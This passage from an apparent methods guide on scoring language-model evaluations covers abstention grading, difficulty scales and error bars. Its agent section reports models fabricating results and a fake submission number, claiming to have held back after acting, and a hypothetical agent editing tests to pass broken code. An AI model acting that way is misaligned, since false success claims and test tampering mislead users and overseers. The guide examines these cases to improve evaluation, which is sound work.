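| Qwen3-30B-A3B (main grader) | 97.1% | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 11 |
| Text-matching rule | 83.8% | 39 |

The gap between the model graders and the text-matching rule is large, but the two model graders differ by only four replies, which is too few to rank them. With a sample of this size, the main grader's true error rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%. The exact percentages also may not carry over to other studies, because the random replies all came from one style of prompt and the labels depend partly on another language model's judgement.

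Moon also examined 60 replies on which the main grader and the text-matching rule disagreed. The main grader matched the labels on 52 replies, and the rule matched them on 6. A sample like this is an efficient way to find out which grader is more reliable when they differ, but it can't give an overall error rate because it leaves out every reply on which they agree, including those that both get wrong.

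The text-matching rule, which relied on the first sentence of a reply, missed more abstentions in some models than in others, which is worse for comparisons than a uniform error. When Moon stated a scoring rule in the prompt without prescribing a form of reply, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% abstained without declaring it there. In three of the four model families (OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), nearly every abstention was undeclared, so the rule recorded almost none. OLMo 3 usually declares its abstentions, so a researcher who had tested the rule only on that family might have thought it worked well. For one reasoning model, the main grader coded 20% of replies as abstentions, while the text-matching rule coded 1%. Grading with the text-matching rule also changed two of Moon's formal conclusions about which questions the models decline.

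Text matching costs almost nothing, always gives the same result, and works well when replies must take a fixed form, such as a single letter or the words "I abstain". But requiring a fixed form can change how often models abstain. In Moon's study, telling models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at one setting.

A grader that agrees closely with human reviewers overall can still make frequent errors on one of the grades. Wei and colleagues read 100 replies of each grade and disagreed with their grader on two of the 300. In another check, a person answered 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. The team read those 56 and found that 15 were right. The grader had wrongly failed 1.5% of all the answers, but more than a quarter of its "incorrect" marks were mistakes. It could similarly inflate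 the share of wrong answers for a very accurate model.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, partly corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 95% of replies are incorrect, a grader that marks everything "incorrect" agrees with the labels 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0. Moon's main grader had a kappa of 0.95, so its high agreement did not come from one outcome dominating the sample.

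An audit can also be used to correct the results. Suppose a grader reports 50% correct, 30% avoidant and 20% incorrect, and a researcher reads 100 replies of each grade. All the "correct" marks are right, but 10 of the 100 "avoidant" replies are really wrong answers, and 5 of the 100 "incorrect" ones are really abstentions. The corrected shares are:

i = 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 22%

a = 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 28%

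The correction's accuracy depends on the samples used to estimate it. Each model should have a separate audit, since models phrase their abstentions differently. If results are reported by difficulty, the audit needs to include enough easy questions, because a few grading errors there could account for most of the apparent wrong answers.

### Counting every non-answer as wrong

Some benchmarks record only whether an answer was correct, so they don't have to separate avoidant answers from incorrect ones. One is *JMed48k*, a set of questions from Japan's licensing examinations for 11 health professions, from physicians to midwives. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report accuracy for 21 models on a fixed set of 12,484 questions. They also ask the 2,579 questions that come with images a second time without the images, and sort each question by whether the model was correct both times, only with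 the image, only without it, or neither time. Refusals have no separate category, so they can only count as failures.

The main reason to count skipped questions in the denominator is to stop a model from raising its accuracy by skipping hard ones. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right. If it skips the 30 it finds hardest, it might get 58 of the other 70 right. Its accuracy would rise from 60% to 83% if the skipped questions were excluded, even though it gave two fewer correct answers. With all 100 questions in the denominator, its accuracy would be 58%.

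Counting avoidant answers as incorrect also suits some uses. It makes sense to give no marks for a blank when testing whether a model would pass a licensing examination. In an automated process that needs a value in every field, a missing value may stop the work just as a wrong one does when a later check catches it. Grading also becomes simpler and probably more accurate, because graders don't have to distinguish vague answers from wrong ones.

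Like any accuracy score, this policy counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong drug dose. It can also complicate other measurements. Xun and colleagues found that when they removed the images, a small fraction of responses from OpenAI's GPT-5 models were refusals. They had to run an extra test, in which they made the models guess, to confirm that these refusals reflected real uncertainty and not a failure to read the output. Declining seems reasonable when a question asks about a missing X-ray, but it can make the images appear more helpful. If a model declines 10 of 100 such questions, each with five options, it misses the roughly two correct answers that random guessing would have produced. The images then appear to add about two more points to its accuracy than they would for an otherwise identical model that guesses. Xun and colleagues therefore give alternative versions of the image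 effect.

Reporting all three counts with a fixed denominator keeps the benefits of the count-as-wrong policy without this drawback. Accuracy, c, is the same score that policy would give, and skipping a question can never raise it. Readers who consider non-answers failures can use c alone, while others can also use a and i. Skipping questions can raise prudence and selective accuracy, so neither should be reported without c.

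The denominator has to be the same for every model. Xun and colleagues left out 93 questions because the health ministry had withdrawn them or had not published a usable answer. These exclusions are harmless because they do not depend on any model's replies. Leaving out questions because a particular model timed out or refused would bring back the problem that the fixed denominator is meant to solve.

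### Agents that act as well as answer

An agent can say one thing and do another, so its final message is not enough to classify what happened. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments such as bank accounts, file systems and travel bookings. The two tasks in a pair are the same except for one change. The agent should do one of them, but in the other something is missing, contradictory or dangerous, so it should refuse or ask for clarification. A model passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

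For each run, the team checked the log of the agent's actions and used a language-model judge to look for signs of abstention in the final message. On tasks where the agent only has to provide information, there is no critical action to withhold, so the judge's verdict determines the result. The table shows how the runs divided when the agent should have abstained.

| | Message declined or raised the problem | Message did not |
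|---|---|---|
| Agent withheld the action | 59.9% | 17.8% |
| Agent took the action | 2.6% | 19.7% |

Liu and colleagues count only the 59.9% as successful. The 17.8% of runs in which the agent held back without saying so are the hardest to score, because nothing harmful happened but the user was left with nothing to act on. When the team gave these runs half credit, the ranking of the models hardly changed. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. With full credit, the correlation fell to 0.809. Kimi K2.5, which held back silently in 37.6% of its runs, went from passing 33.5% of pairs to 57.6%. Claude Opus 4.7, which had tied for first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro, dropped to fifth because it seldom held back silently and so had less to gain.

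Full credit seems too generous, because some of these agents did more than stay silent. In one disaster-relief task, Gemini 3 Flash was supposed to check what supplies were available before submitting a request, but the tool for checking was missing. It used no tools, made up the quantities, and gave the user the number of a submission that did not exist. This run belongs with the 17.8% if runs are sorted only by action and message, since the agent took no action and did not decline. But the user would think supplies were on their way. It would be better to code a silent stop as avoidant and a false claim of success as incorrect.

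Runs in which the agent acts and then claims to have held back are also incorrect. They made up only 2.6% of the total, but a grader that read only the final message would have passed them all. The log should record attempted actions as well as completed ones. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account and failed only because the simulated balance was too low. A grader that checked the balance afterwards would have found it unchanged and concluded that the models had held back.

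Agent runs can also end without a usable response. Of the 83 that did, 77 had reached the step limit, four were empty, and two were refusals imposed by the model's provider. Liu and colleagues excluded the affected pairs from their main results, then recalculated them with those pairs counted as failures. The ranking barely changed, but GPT-4o, with 25 affected pairs, fell from 33.3% to 30.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 moved slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

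The judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with the majority of human raters on 97.1% of 277 responses, compared with 94.2% for GLM-5 and 87.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its errors were mostly responses it marked as avoidant when the human majority did not, including all four errors in the first round of 200 responses. Because GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test, the team had GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regrade the responses of three models, and found no sign that GPT-5.4 favoured OpenAI's models.

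Some agent tasks need a fourth outcome. Suppose an agent is asked to repair a program and instead edits the tests so that the broken program passes. Coding the run as correct would reward the tampering, and coding it as incorrect would group it with honest attempts that failed. It isn't avoidant either. The simplest solution is to count such runs separately and calculate the overall score twice, once with them as passes and once as failures. If the two scores are far apart, neither should be used alone as a measure of what the agent can do.

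## Placing questions on a difficulty scale

After coding the responses, a researcher has to order the questions from easy to hard to see where the wrong answers fall. No ordering is neutral, because difficulty depends on who is answering. A chemist and a translator would rank the same questions differently, and a language model's failures may not follow either ranking.

Researchers have ordered questions by how hard people expect them to be, how many people answer them correctly, a countable feature of the question, how long a skilled person needs, ratings of the knowledge and skill required, and how many other models fail. Each measure supports a different kind of claim, and the last can make a result true by definition.

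### What people expect to find hard

Zhou and colleagues based their scale on how difficult people expect questions to be. For the science questions, they blended two existing human ratings. For the other four benchmarks, they looked for a feature that a computer can compute and that closely follows people's expectations. For sums, the candidates included the number of digits and the number of carries. For anagrams, they included the length of the word, how common it is and how thoroughly its letters are scrambled.

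To choose between the candidates, the team ran a survey, which they call human study S1, with paid participants from the recruitment platform Prolific. It covered how hard people thought the tasks were, how well they did on them and how confident they felt. The team kept the feature that correlated best with expectations:

| Benchmark | Feature |
|---|---|
| Addition | number of carries |
| Anagram | number of letters |
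| Locality | how little known the city is |
| Transforms | length of the input and output in words, combined with the number of character edits that turn one into the other |

Carries and letters are in different units, so the team converted each feature f to a common scale from 0 to 100 with a logistic curve:

difficulty = 100 / (1 + exp(−s × (f − m)))

Here m is the value of the feature at which people expect half of all people to fail, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. The published examples are enough to calculate m and s for two of the benchmarks. The three example sums have 1, 3 and 9 carries and difficulties of 35.25, 65.04 and 98.67. Fitting the curve to the first two gives m = 1.99 and s = 0.614, and the fitted curve reproduces the third difficulty. For anagrams, the same method gives m = 6.96 letters and s = 0.376.

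| Carries in the sum | Difficulty | Letters in the anagram | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 35 | 5 | 32 |
| 2 | 50 | 7 | 50 |
| 5 | 86 | 10 | 76 |
| 10 | 99 | 19 | 99 |

No sum, however short, can score below 23, so the addition benchmark has nothing at the bottom of the difficulty scale. The sum 3913 + 92, which the team gives as an example of a simple prompt, has two carries and so a difficulty of 50. That seems high unless people have to do the sum in their heads. It also scores higher than 24427 + 7120, which has longer numbers but only one carry. Every sum with ten or more carries scores above 99, so the scale hardly separates long sums from enormous ones.

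The conversion doesn't change the order of the questions within a benchmark. The curve always rises, so a sum with more carries is harder whatever the values of m and s. The conversion matters only for comparisons between benchmarks, such as the claim that a model fails on anagrams at a lower difficulty than on sums. Zhou and colleagues advise caution with these comparisons, especially when the differences are small, because the difficulty values are estimates from one sample of people and depend on the fitted curve.

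A countable feature is easy to compute, gives the same value every time, does not depend on any model's results, and lets a researcher produce as many new questions as needed at a chosen level. But it leaves out everything else about the question. "Myyum" (yummy) has a difficulty of 32, and so would an anagram of an obscure five-letter word. The transforms feature measures length and editing effort, so a long, tedious reformatting job may rank above a short one that needs careful thought.

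### How many people succeed

A researcher can give people the questions and count how many fail, instead of asking them what they expect. The two measures can disagree. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the price of the ball is obvious and answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. People expect this question to be easy, though it is fairly hard when measured by actual success. A model that answers 10 cents has failed where its users feel safe, which only the expectation scale would show. Actual success is the better measure for comparing the model with people.

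Raw failure rates can mislead when different people try different questions. Strong chess players, for example, tend to get harder puzzles. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), a collection of six datasets with difficulty labels, uses ratings to address this. For its puzzles from the chess site Lichess, it uses Glicko-2, which rates players and puzzles on one scale. Each attempt counts as a game between the player and the puzzle, so a puzzle's rating rises more when a strong player fails it than when a beginner does.

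Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does something similar with a formula. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The constant k sets how quickly the chance moves away from 50% as the gap between them grows. With k = 1, a test-taker of ability 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1, 50% on one of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 3. With k = 2, the chances are 98%, 50% and 2%.

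A computer program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. Suppose half of a group of strong players (ability 2) solve one puzzle, and half of a group of weak players (ability 0) solve another. Both puzzles have a 50% failure rate, but the first has difficulty 2 and the second has difficulty 0. With k = 1, a player of ability 1 would solve the first puzzle 27% of the time and the second 73%.

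Multiple-choice questions need an extra term, because someone who knows nothing can still guess. If g is the chance of guessing correctly, the formula becomes

P(correct) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

With four options, g is 0.25, and the test-taker's chance on the question of difficulty 3 rises from 12% to 34%. Leaving out g would make hard multiple-choice questions look easier than they are. The 34% success rate would put this question's difficulty only 0.67 above the test-taker's ability, when the true gap is 2.

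The guessing term assumes that the test-taker always guesses, which is wrong for a model that sometimes declines. If a model declines half of the questions it can't answer and guesses the rest with a 25% chance of being right, it gets only 12.5% of them right by luck. Zhou and colleagues allow for this on their science benchmark by deducting 25% of the answers a model gave, excluding avoidant responses.

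A limitation that matters more for reliability is that the formula assumes success approaches 100% as questions get easier. A model that gets one question in ten wrong, however easy the questions are, violates that assumption, and the fitted curve will hide the errors a user most needs to know about. Some versions of the formula allow for such errors by adding an upper limit below 100%. Comparing the curve with the raw results on the easiest questions can also reveal them.

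In item response theory, too, the measured difficulty depends on whose results are used. For its questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, *Easy2Hard-Bench* estimates difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. These estimates look just like ones based on human results, but they measure how hard the questions are for models.

### How long a skilled person takes

For longer tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, researchers can measure difficulty by how long a skilled person takes. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses this measure to summarize a model's results as a "time horizon". The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

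The calculation resembles item response theory, with the difficulty measured in advance. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's 50% horizon, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The logarithms make each doubling of a task's length an equal step in difficulty. METR gives models tasks of many lengths, fits the curve to their successes and failures, and takes the horizon to be the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

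Two models can have the same 50% horizon and still differ greatly in how far a user can trust them. The table shows two invented models with one-hour horizons. The second has a steeper curve.

| Chance of success | Task length with k = 0.6 | Task length with k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 18 seconds | 4 minutes |

A user who can tolerate one failure in five can give the second model tasks more than twice as long as the first model's. For a user who can tolerate only one in a hundred, both models are far less useful than "one hour" suggests. The 99% figures are the least certain, though, because they depend heavily on the shape of the curve at its easy end.

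Time is a natural scale for agents, since people also estimate the size of a job by how long it takes. It works less well for short factual questions, because someone who knows who won an award answers at once, while someone who doesn't may never work it out. A task can also take a long time without being difficult, either because it has many simple steps or because the person timed was new to the program and had to learn it. Like accuracy, the curve doesn't distinguish an agent that admits it is stuck from one that hands over broken work.

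### What a question demands

All of these methods rank questions in a single order, which reveals little about why a model fails. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a preprint by several of the researchers behind the 2024 study of 32 models, sets out scales that describe what a question requires. *Nature* later published a version by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026).

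The method starts with a written rubric for each kind of demand, describing what a question at each level looks like. Language models use the rubrics to score every question, and the researchers check how well different raters agree. A question about an obscure chemical reaction might score high for specialist knowledge and low for calculation, while a long sum might have the reverse scores. Plotting a model's success against the level of one demand gives a curve for that ability, and the curves together form a profile of the model. The researchers also train a separate program, an "assessor", to predict from a question's demands whether a given model will answer it correctly.

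A profile on demand scales can show that a model fails on specialist knowledge but handles long chains of reasoning well, whereas an overall difficulty score would mix the two. The ratings also describe the question itself, so they don't depend on how many people or models got it wrong. The main weakness is that a language model doing the rating may underrate exactly those demands that language models handle badly, so people should check a sample of the ratings, preferably including questions that look trivial.

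### When the scale comes from models themselves

The cheapest source of difficulty labels is often the models' own results. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, define the difficulty of a question as

D = (number of reference models that fail the question) / (number of reference models)

The reference set for mathematics problems has eight models, so a problem that six of them fail has a difficulty D of 0.75. Anyone who has the models' answers can calculate D for a whole benchmark without human participants.

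A difficulty scale based on the tested model's own failures is circular, because it guarantees that accuracy falls as difficulty rises, even if the failures are random. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, it gets about 600 right and 400 wrong. If the researcher then labels the 600 "easy" and the 400 "hard", the model's accuracy is 100% on easy questions and 0% on hard ones. Its errors look perfectly predictable, but on a second run it would get about 60% of each group right.

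Bao and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the model under test and calculating D from the other seven. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, do the same with four models, calling a question easy if the other three all got it right and hard if they all got it wrong. On questions that a model had first answered correctly, they measured how often it switched to a particular wrong answer when the prompt claimed that somebody else had chosen it. On English questions, the models switched 6.6% of the time when the question was easy and 27.8% when it was hard, though the second figure is uncertain. The scale therefore predicted how often models switched, which its definition did not guarantee.

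Leaving out the tested model keeps its own chance results from affecting the difficulty scale, but doesn't correct for weaknesses that models share. Models learn from much the same text and often fail the same questions. Ravikiran and Vohra compared which questions pairs of models got right and found correlations of 0.40 to 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. They take this as support for the scale, which is reasonable if the purpose is to predict how another model will do. Shared failures are a problem, however, when the purpose is to find surprising errors. Most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested failed the question about the pen and the coffee, so a scale based on those models would label it hard. The results would then no longer count the failure as an error on an easy question, even though any user would still be surprised by it.

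The difficulty scale also depends on the choice of reference models. Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four and, for each group, ranked the problems by how many of its models failed them. The two rankings correlated at 0.849 on E2H-AMC, the part of *Easy2Hard-Bench* drawn from American mathematics competitions, but at only 0.519 on HARP, another set of competition problems. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since four models can give only five levels of difficulty. Even high agreement would show only that the scale is repeatable, because both groups may have the same weaknesses.

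A single model's answers can also give a rough estimate of how difficult a problem is for other models. Bao and colleagues reworded each problem in seven ways that kept its meaning, then measured inconsistency as the share of answer pairs that disagreed. On one complex-number problem, a model answered E twice and A three times, and gave no readable answer to the other two versions. Only four of the 21 possible pairs matched, so the inconsistency was 17/21, or 0.81. Six of the eight reference models had failed the problem. Averaged over four models, the correlation between a model's inconsistency and the other models' failure rate was 0.557 on E2H-AMC and 0.532 on HARP. It remained positive on problems the model had originally answered correctly, so the measure reflects more than the model's own errors. This could be useful for a new benchmark without difficulty labels, but using a model's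 inconsistency to set the scale for that same model would reintroduce the circularity.

### Does human difficulty still predict success?

A human difficulty scale is useful to users only if models fail where people expect them to. In the 2024 study, human difficulty correlated strongly with accuracy for nearly all the models tested. Newer results are more mixed.

Bao and colleagues compared their reference models' failure rates with the mathematics problems' human difficulty labels. The correlation was 0.535 on E2H-AMC and 0.354 on HARP. On HARP, a model's inconsistency therefore predicted other models' failures better than the human labels did.

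The lower figures may reflect a difference in method rather than a decline in the usefulness of human difficulty since 2024. Zhou and colleagues correlated difficulty with the average accuracy in each of their 30 groups of questions, which smooths out most of the variation between individual questions. Suppose a model's chance of success falls evenly from 90% on the easiest questions to 50% on the hardest. The correlation between difficulty and the individual answers is then about 0.25, but if each group has about 100 questions, the correlation between difficulty and the group averages is above 0.9. Human difficulty can therefore be a good guide to how often a model will fail over many questions even if it poorly predicts whether the model will fail on the next one.

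In *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) test language models, including a recent one, on puzzles they wrote in which three clues describe different meanings of one Dutch word. For example, *advocaat* can mean a lawyer or a drink similar to eggnog, and it is also the surname of a football coach. Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. The table shows how often several models found the word, grouped by how many of the three speakers found it.

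| Model | No one (43 puzzles) | One person (47) | Two people (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fietje 2 Instruct | 4.3% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that defeated all three people, so human difficulty no longer marked a point beyond which the model usually failed. Errors were still more likely on puzzles that people found harder. The model's failure rate was 27.5% on the puzzles nobody solved, almost six times the 4.7% on those everybody solved. About half of its errors fell on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved, which make up just over a fifth of the test.

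The weakest model in the table, Fietje 2 Instruct, shows hardly any pattern because it failed almost everywhere. A difficulty scale is most informative about a model that succeeds on some questions and fails on a fair number. At the other extreme, Sol made so few errors on the easier puzzles that the difference between 93.4% and 95.3% could easily be chance.

Three people are too few to establish that a puzzle is beyond human ability. If half of all Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, all three would still have a one in eight chance of missing it. Some of the 43 puzzles are therefore probably of ordinary difficulty, which makes Sol's result on them a little less remarkable. Van Noord and Voors also took the clues from Dutch Wikipedia, which the models had very likely seen in training. Remembering the source could help considerably, since a simple search program with access to the Wikipedia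 descriptions and a list of 2,087 possible answers solved 69% of the puzzles.

The better of the two people who attempted all 200 puzzles solved 122, left 47 blank and gave 31 wrong answers, so most of this person's failures came from not thinking of a satisfactory word. A model that can produce and check many candidates has less trouble with that, which may be why Sol gained so much from reasoning. Van Noord and Voors examined the puzzles that only the model solved and found no single cause, though they too suspect that the model is better at generating and judging candidates.

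People and models both did better when the answer was a common word, with a correlation of 0.34 for people and 0.45 for models, and when the related Wikipedia pages had more readers. Both learn more about things that come up often, so human difficulty should still help predict how models do on questions of knowledge and vocabulary.

On other tasks, difficulty for people may have less bearing on how well models do. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 published results in which language models marked schoolchildren's short written answers. Hardy used agreement between human markers to measure how hard each marking task was for people, and found that this had no observable effect on how well the models did. Some of the tasks that were easiest for people were the hardest for models. The results cover only ten exam questions, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Still,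 it is plausible that difficulty differs between people and models here, because marking a child's answer means working out what the child meant despite odd spelling and wording, which people do easily.

### Choosing a scale

The choice depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

| Purpose | Scale | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Find errors that would surprise users | people's expectations | the people surveyed may differ from the users |
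| Compare a model with people | share of people who succeed | too few people per question |
| Find where performance breaks down as a task grows | a countable feature | other sources of difficulty go unnoticed |
| Decide how long a job to give an agent | time a skilled person needs | long tasks may be easy, and short ones hard |
| Find out which ability a model lacks | rated demands | errors by the rater |
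| Predict which questions another model will fail | failure rates of other models | shared weaknesses count as difficulty |

People's expectations of difficulty are the natural choice of scale for judging reliability. Researchers should survey the people who will use the model, because a question about drug interactions may seem easy to a pharmacist and hard to a patient. They should also fix the scale before looking at the tested model's answers, so that nobody can excuse an error by rating the question as harder afterwards.

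If the budget allows, a second scale based on other models' results helps explain errors identified using the first. If the tested model fails a question that is easy for both people and other models, the problem is probably specific to that model, and switching to another may solve it. If the question is easy for people but most models fail it, switching is unlikely to help, and the user needs a warning or a different kind of tool.

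## Plotting and summarising results by difficulty

After coding each response as correct, avoided or wrong and placing each question on the difficulty scale, a researcher can plot how often each outcome occurs as questions get harder. The plot is easy to misread because each bar may represent only a couple of dozen questions. Indices that summarise the plot in a single number can also get worse even when the model has improved.

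### From ranked questions to stacked bars

The plot uses bins with equal numbers of questions. Zhou and colleagues used 30 bins. If the model answered each question several times, for example once for each of 15 wordings, the researcher averages the outcomes for each question before calculating c, a and i in each bin. Each bin becomes one bar, with correct responses at the bottom, avoidant ones in the middle and incorrect ones on top.

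In this stacking order, the top of the correct segment marks the bin's accuracy and the top of the avoidant segment marks its prudence. A cautious model has a thin incorrect segment in every bin, and its avoidant segment grows as accuracy falls. The invented Model B never declines, so it has no avoidant segment, and its incorrect segment grows by as much as its accuracy falls.

Bins with equal numbers of questions give every bar about the same precision, but they may cover very different ranges of difficulty. They can also split questions of the same difficulty. The 1,570 anagrams, whose difficulty is measured by length, come in only 18 lengths. With about 52 anagrams in a bin, the 100 seven-letter words have to spread over two or three bars, and any difference between those bars has nothing to do with length. Keeping tied questions together avoids this but makes the bins unequal in size.

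Multiple-choice results also need a correction for lucky guesses. Suppose a bin of 100 questions with four options has 50 correct, 20 avoidant and 30 incorrect responses. Zhou and colleagues deduct 25% of the 80 answers given from the correct total, which leaves 30. The older correction used in school testing assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses at random. Every three wrong guesses then imply one lucky guess, so the estimate of known answers is 50 − 30/3 = 40. The flat deduction takes too much from strong models, since one that answered all 100 questions correctly would keep only 75. The older formula can also be inaccurate, because models often pick a plausible wrong option instead of guessing evenly among the options.

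Neither correction should change the share of wrong answers, since users actually receive those answers. But multiple-choice results make a model look safer than it would be without the options. A model that knows nothing and always guesses among four options is wrong 75% of the time, but it would almost always be wrong if it had to produce the answer itself.

### How many questions a bin needs

The main use of the plot is to look for a reliable operating region, a range of difficulty in which wrong answers are rare enough for the intended use. The researcher should set the highest acceptable share of wrong answers in advance, say 2%, then start at the easiest question and extend the range to harder ones for as long as the data rule out a higher share. A reliable region can also lie at the hard end if the model declines nearly every question there.

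If a bar shows no errors in n independent questions, the upper 95% limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no errors when the true error rate is p, to 5% and solving for p. Drug safety researchers use this "rule of three" when a suspected side effect does not appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies within subgroups, such as age groups, and a difficulty bin is a similar subgroup. The table applies the rule to the five benchmarks of the 2024 study, counting each question once.

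| Benchmark | Questions | Per bin | Upper limit on the error rate after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | 105 | 3% |
| Locality | 2,341 | 78 | 4% |
| Anagram | 1,570 | 52 | 6% |
| Science | 1,544 | 51 | 6% |
| Transforms | 730 | 24 | 12% |

On the transforms benchmark, a model that fails one question in nine still has about a 6% chance of an error-free result in any given bin. A model with the same 5% error rate at every difficulty level would have about nine error-free bins out of 30 by chance, and a reader could easily mistake a run of them for a safe region.

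Merging bins lowers the upper limit on the error rate when no errors are observed. The easiest third of the transforms questions contains about 243 questions, and no errors among them would lower the limit to 1.2%. Lowering it to 1% in each of 30 bins would take 9,000 questions. It therefore makes sense to use narrow bins for the plot and a few wide ranges, fixed in advance, for any claim about reliability.

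The rule also assumes that the grader would have caught an error. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a medical trial finds no harm, reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

When a bin does contain errors, the usual margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With one error in 24 questions, this gives a range from −4% to 12%. With no errors it gives a range of zero width, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

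(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For one error in 24 questions, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0.7% to 20%. It is very wide because 24 questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Asking each question in 15 wordings does not solve the problem. A transforms bin then has about 360 responses, and the rule of three would put the limit at 0.8%. But if a model can extract a domain name from an email address in one wording, it can probably do so in the others, so the 360 responses carry much less information than 360 different questions. A standard approximation for the effective number of questions is

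nK / (1 + (K − 1)r),

where K is the number of responses per question and r is the correlation between responses to the same question. With r = 0.5, the 360 responses are worth about 45 independent questions, and the limit is closer to 7%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the size of this effect on real benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in several languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error 1.9 times as large. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the standard error became three times as large. Miller recommends a "clustered" standard error, which adds a term for the correlation within each group, but Bowyer and colleagues found that this also fails when there are few data. For a small bin, it is safer to pick one wording of each question at random and calculate a Wilson interval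 from those responses alone.

Repeated runs of the same prompt raise the same problem. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the temperature is zero and every rerun returns the same answer, so each run adds a data point but no new information. When answers do vary, repeats reduce the part of the error that comes from the model's randomness. In Miller's example, where the questions' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

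Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to steady the results. Doing so may turn a question the model gets right 51% of the time into one it always gets right, and a question it gets right 49% of the time into one it always gets wrong. In a true/false version of the same example, lowering the temperature tripled the variation between questions. The 2024 study used a temperature of zero, but most people's chat programs probably don't.

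To compare two models, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and averaging the differences. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and subtracting the scores cancels out this shared variation. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third, without requiring more data.

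### Fitting curves instead of cutting bins

Bins throw away the order of the questions inside them, and moving the cuts can change the picture. Multinomial regression avoids both problems by fitting smooth curves for all three outcomes at once. It models the ratio of avoidant to correct responses, and of incorrect to correct ones, as exponential functions of difficulty h:

a/c = exp(α₁ + β₁h) and i/c = exp(α₂ + β₂h)

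Because the shares add up to 1, these two ratios determine all three. Software finds the four constants that best fit the responses. The table shows the curves for an invented model with α₁ = −4, β₁ = 0.06, α₂ = −3 and β₂ = 0.03.

| Difficulty | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.6% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 50 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |

As difficulty increases, wrong answers first rise and then fall, because avoidance grows faster than error (β₁ is larger than β₂). Comparing β₁ with β₂ directly tests whether avoidance grows at least as fast as error, and it uses every question. The regression can also include the wording of the prompt, and a separate term for each question accounts for repeated responses.

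*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a simpler model of this kind, in which the probability that a language model abstains is a logistic function of its confidence and the question's difficulty. This simpler model has only two outcomes, abstaining and answering, so it does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

A smooth curve can hide the pattern the researcher is looking for. If a model fails on a small cluster of trivial questions, the fitted curve will spread those failures over the whole easy end of the difficulty range. Plotting the bars behind the curve is an easy way to check for this.

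### The six indicators

The six indicators in the 2024 study come from calculating three quantities, once for correct responses and once for prudent ones. The first quantity is the proportion of responses that are correct (accuracy) or prudent (prudence).

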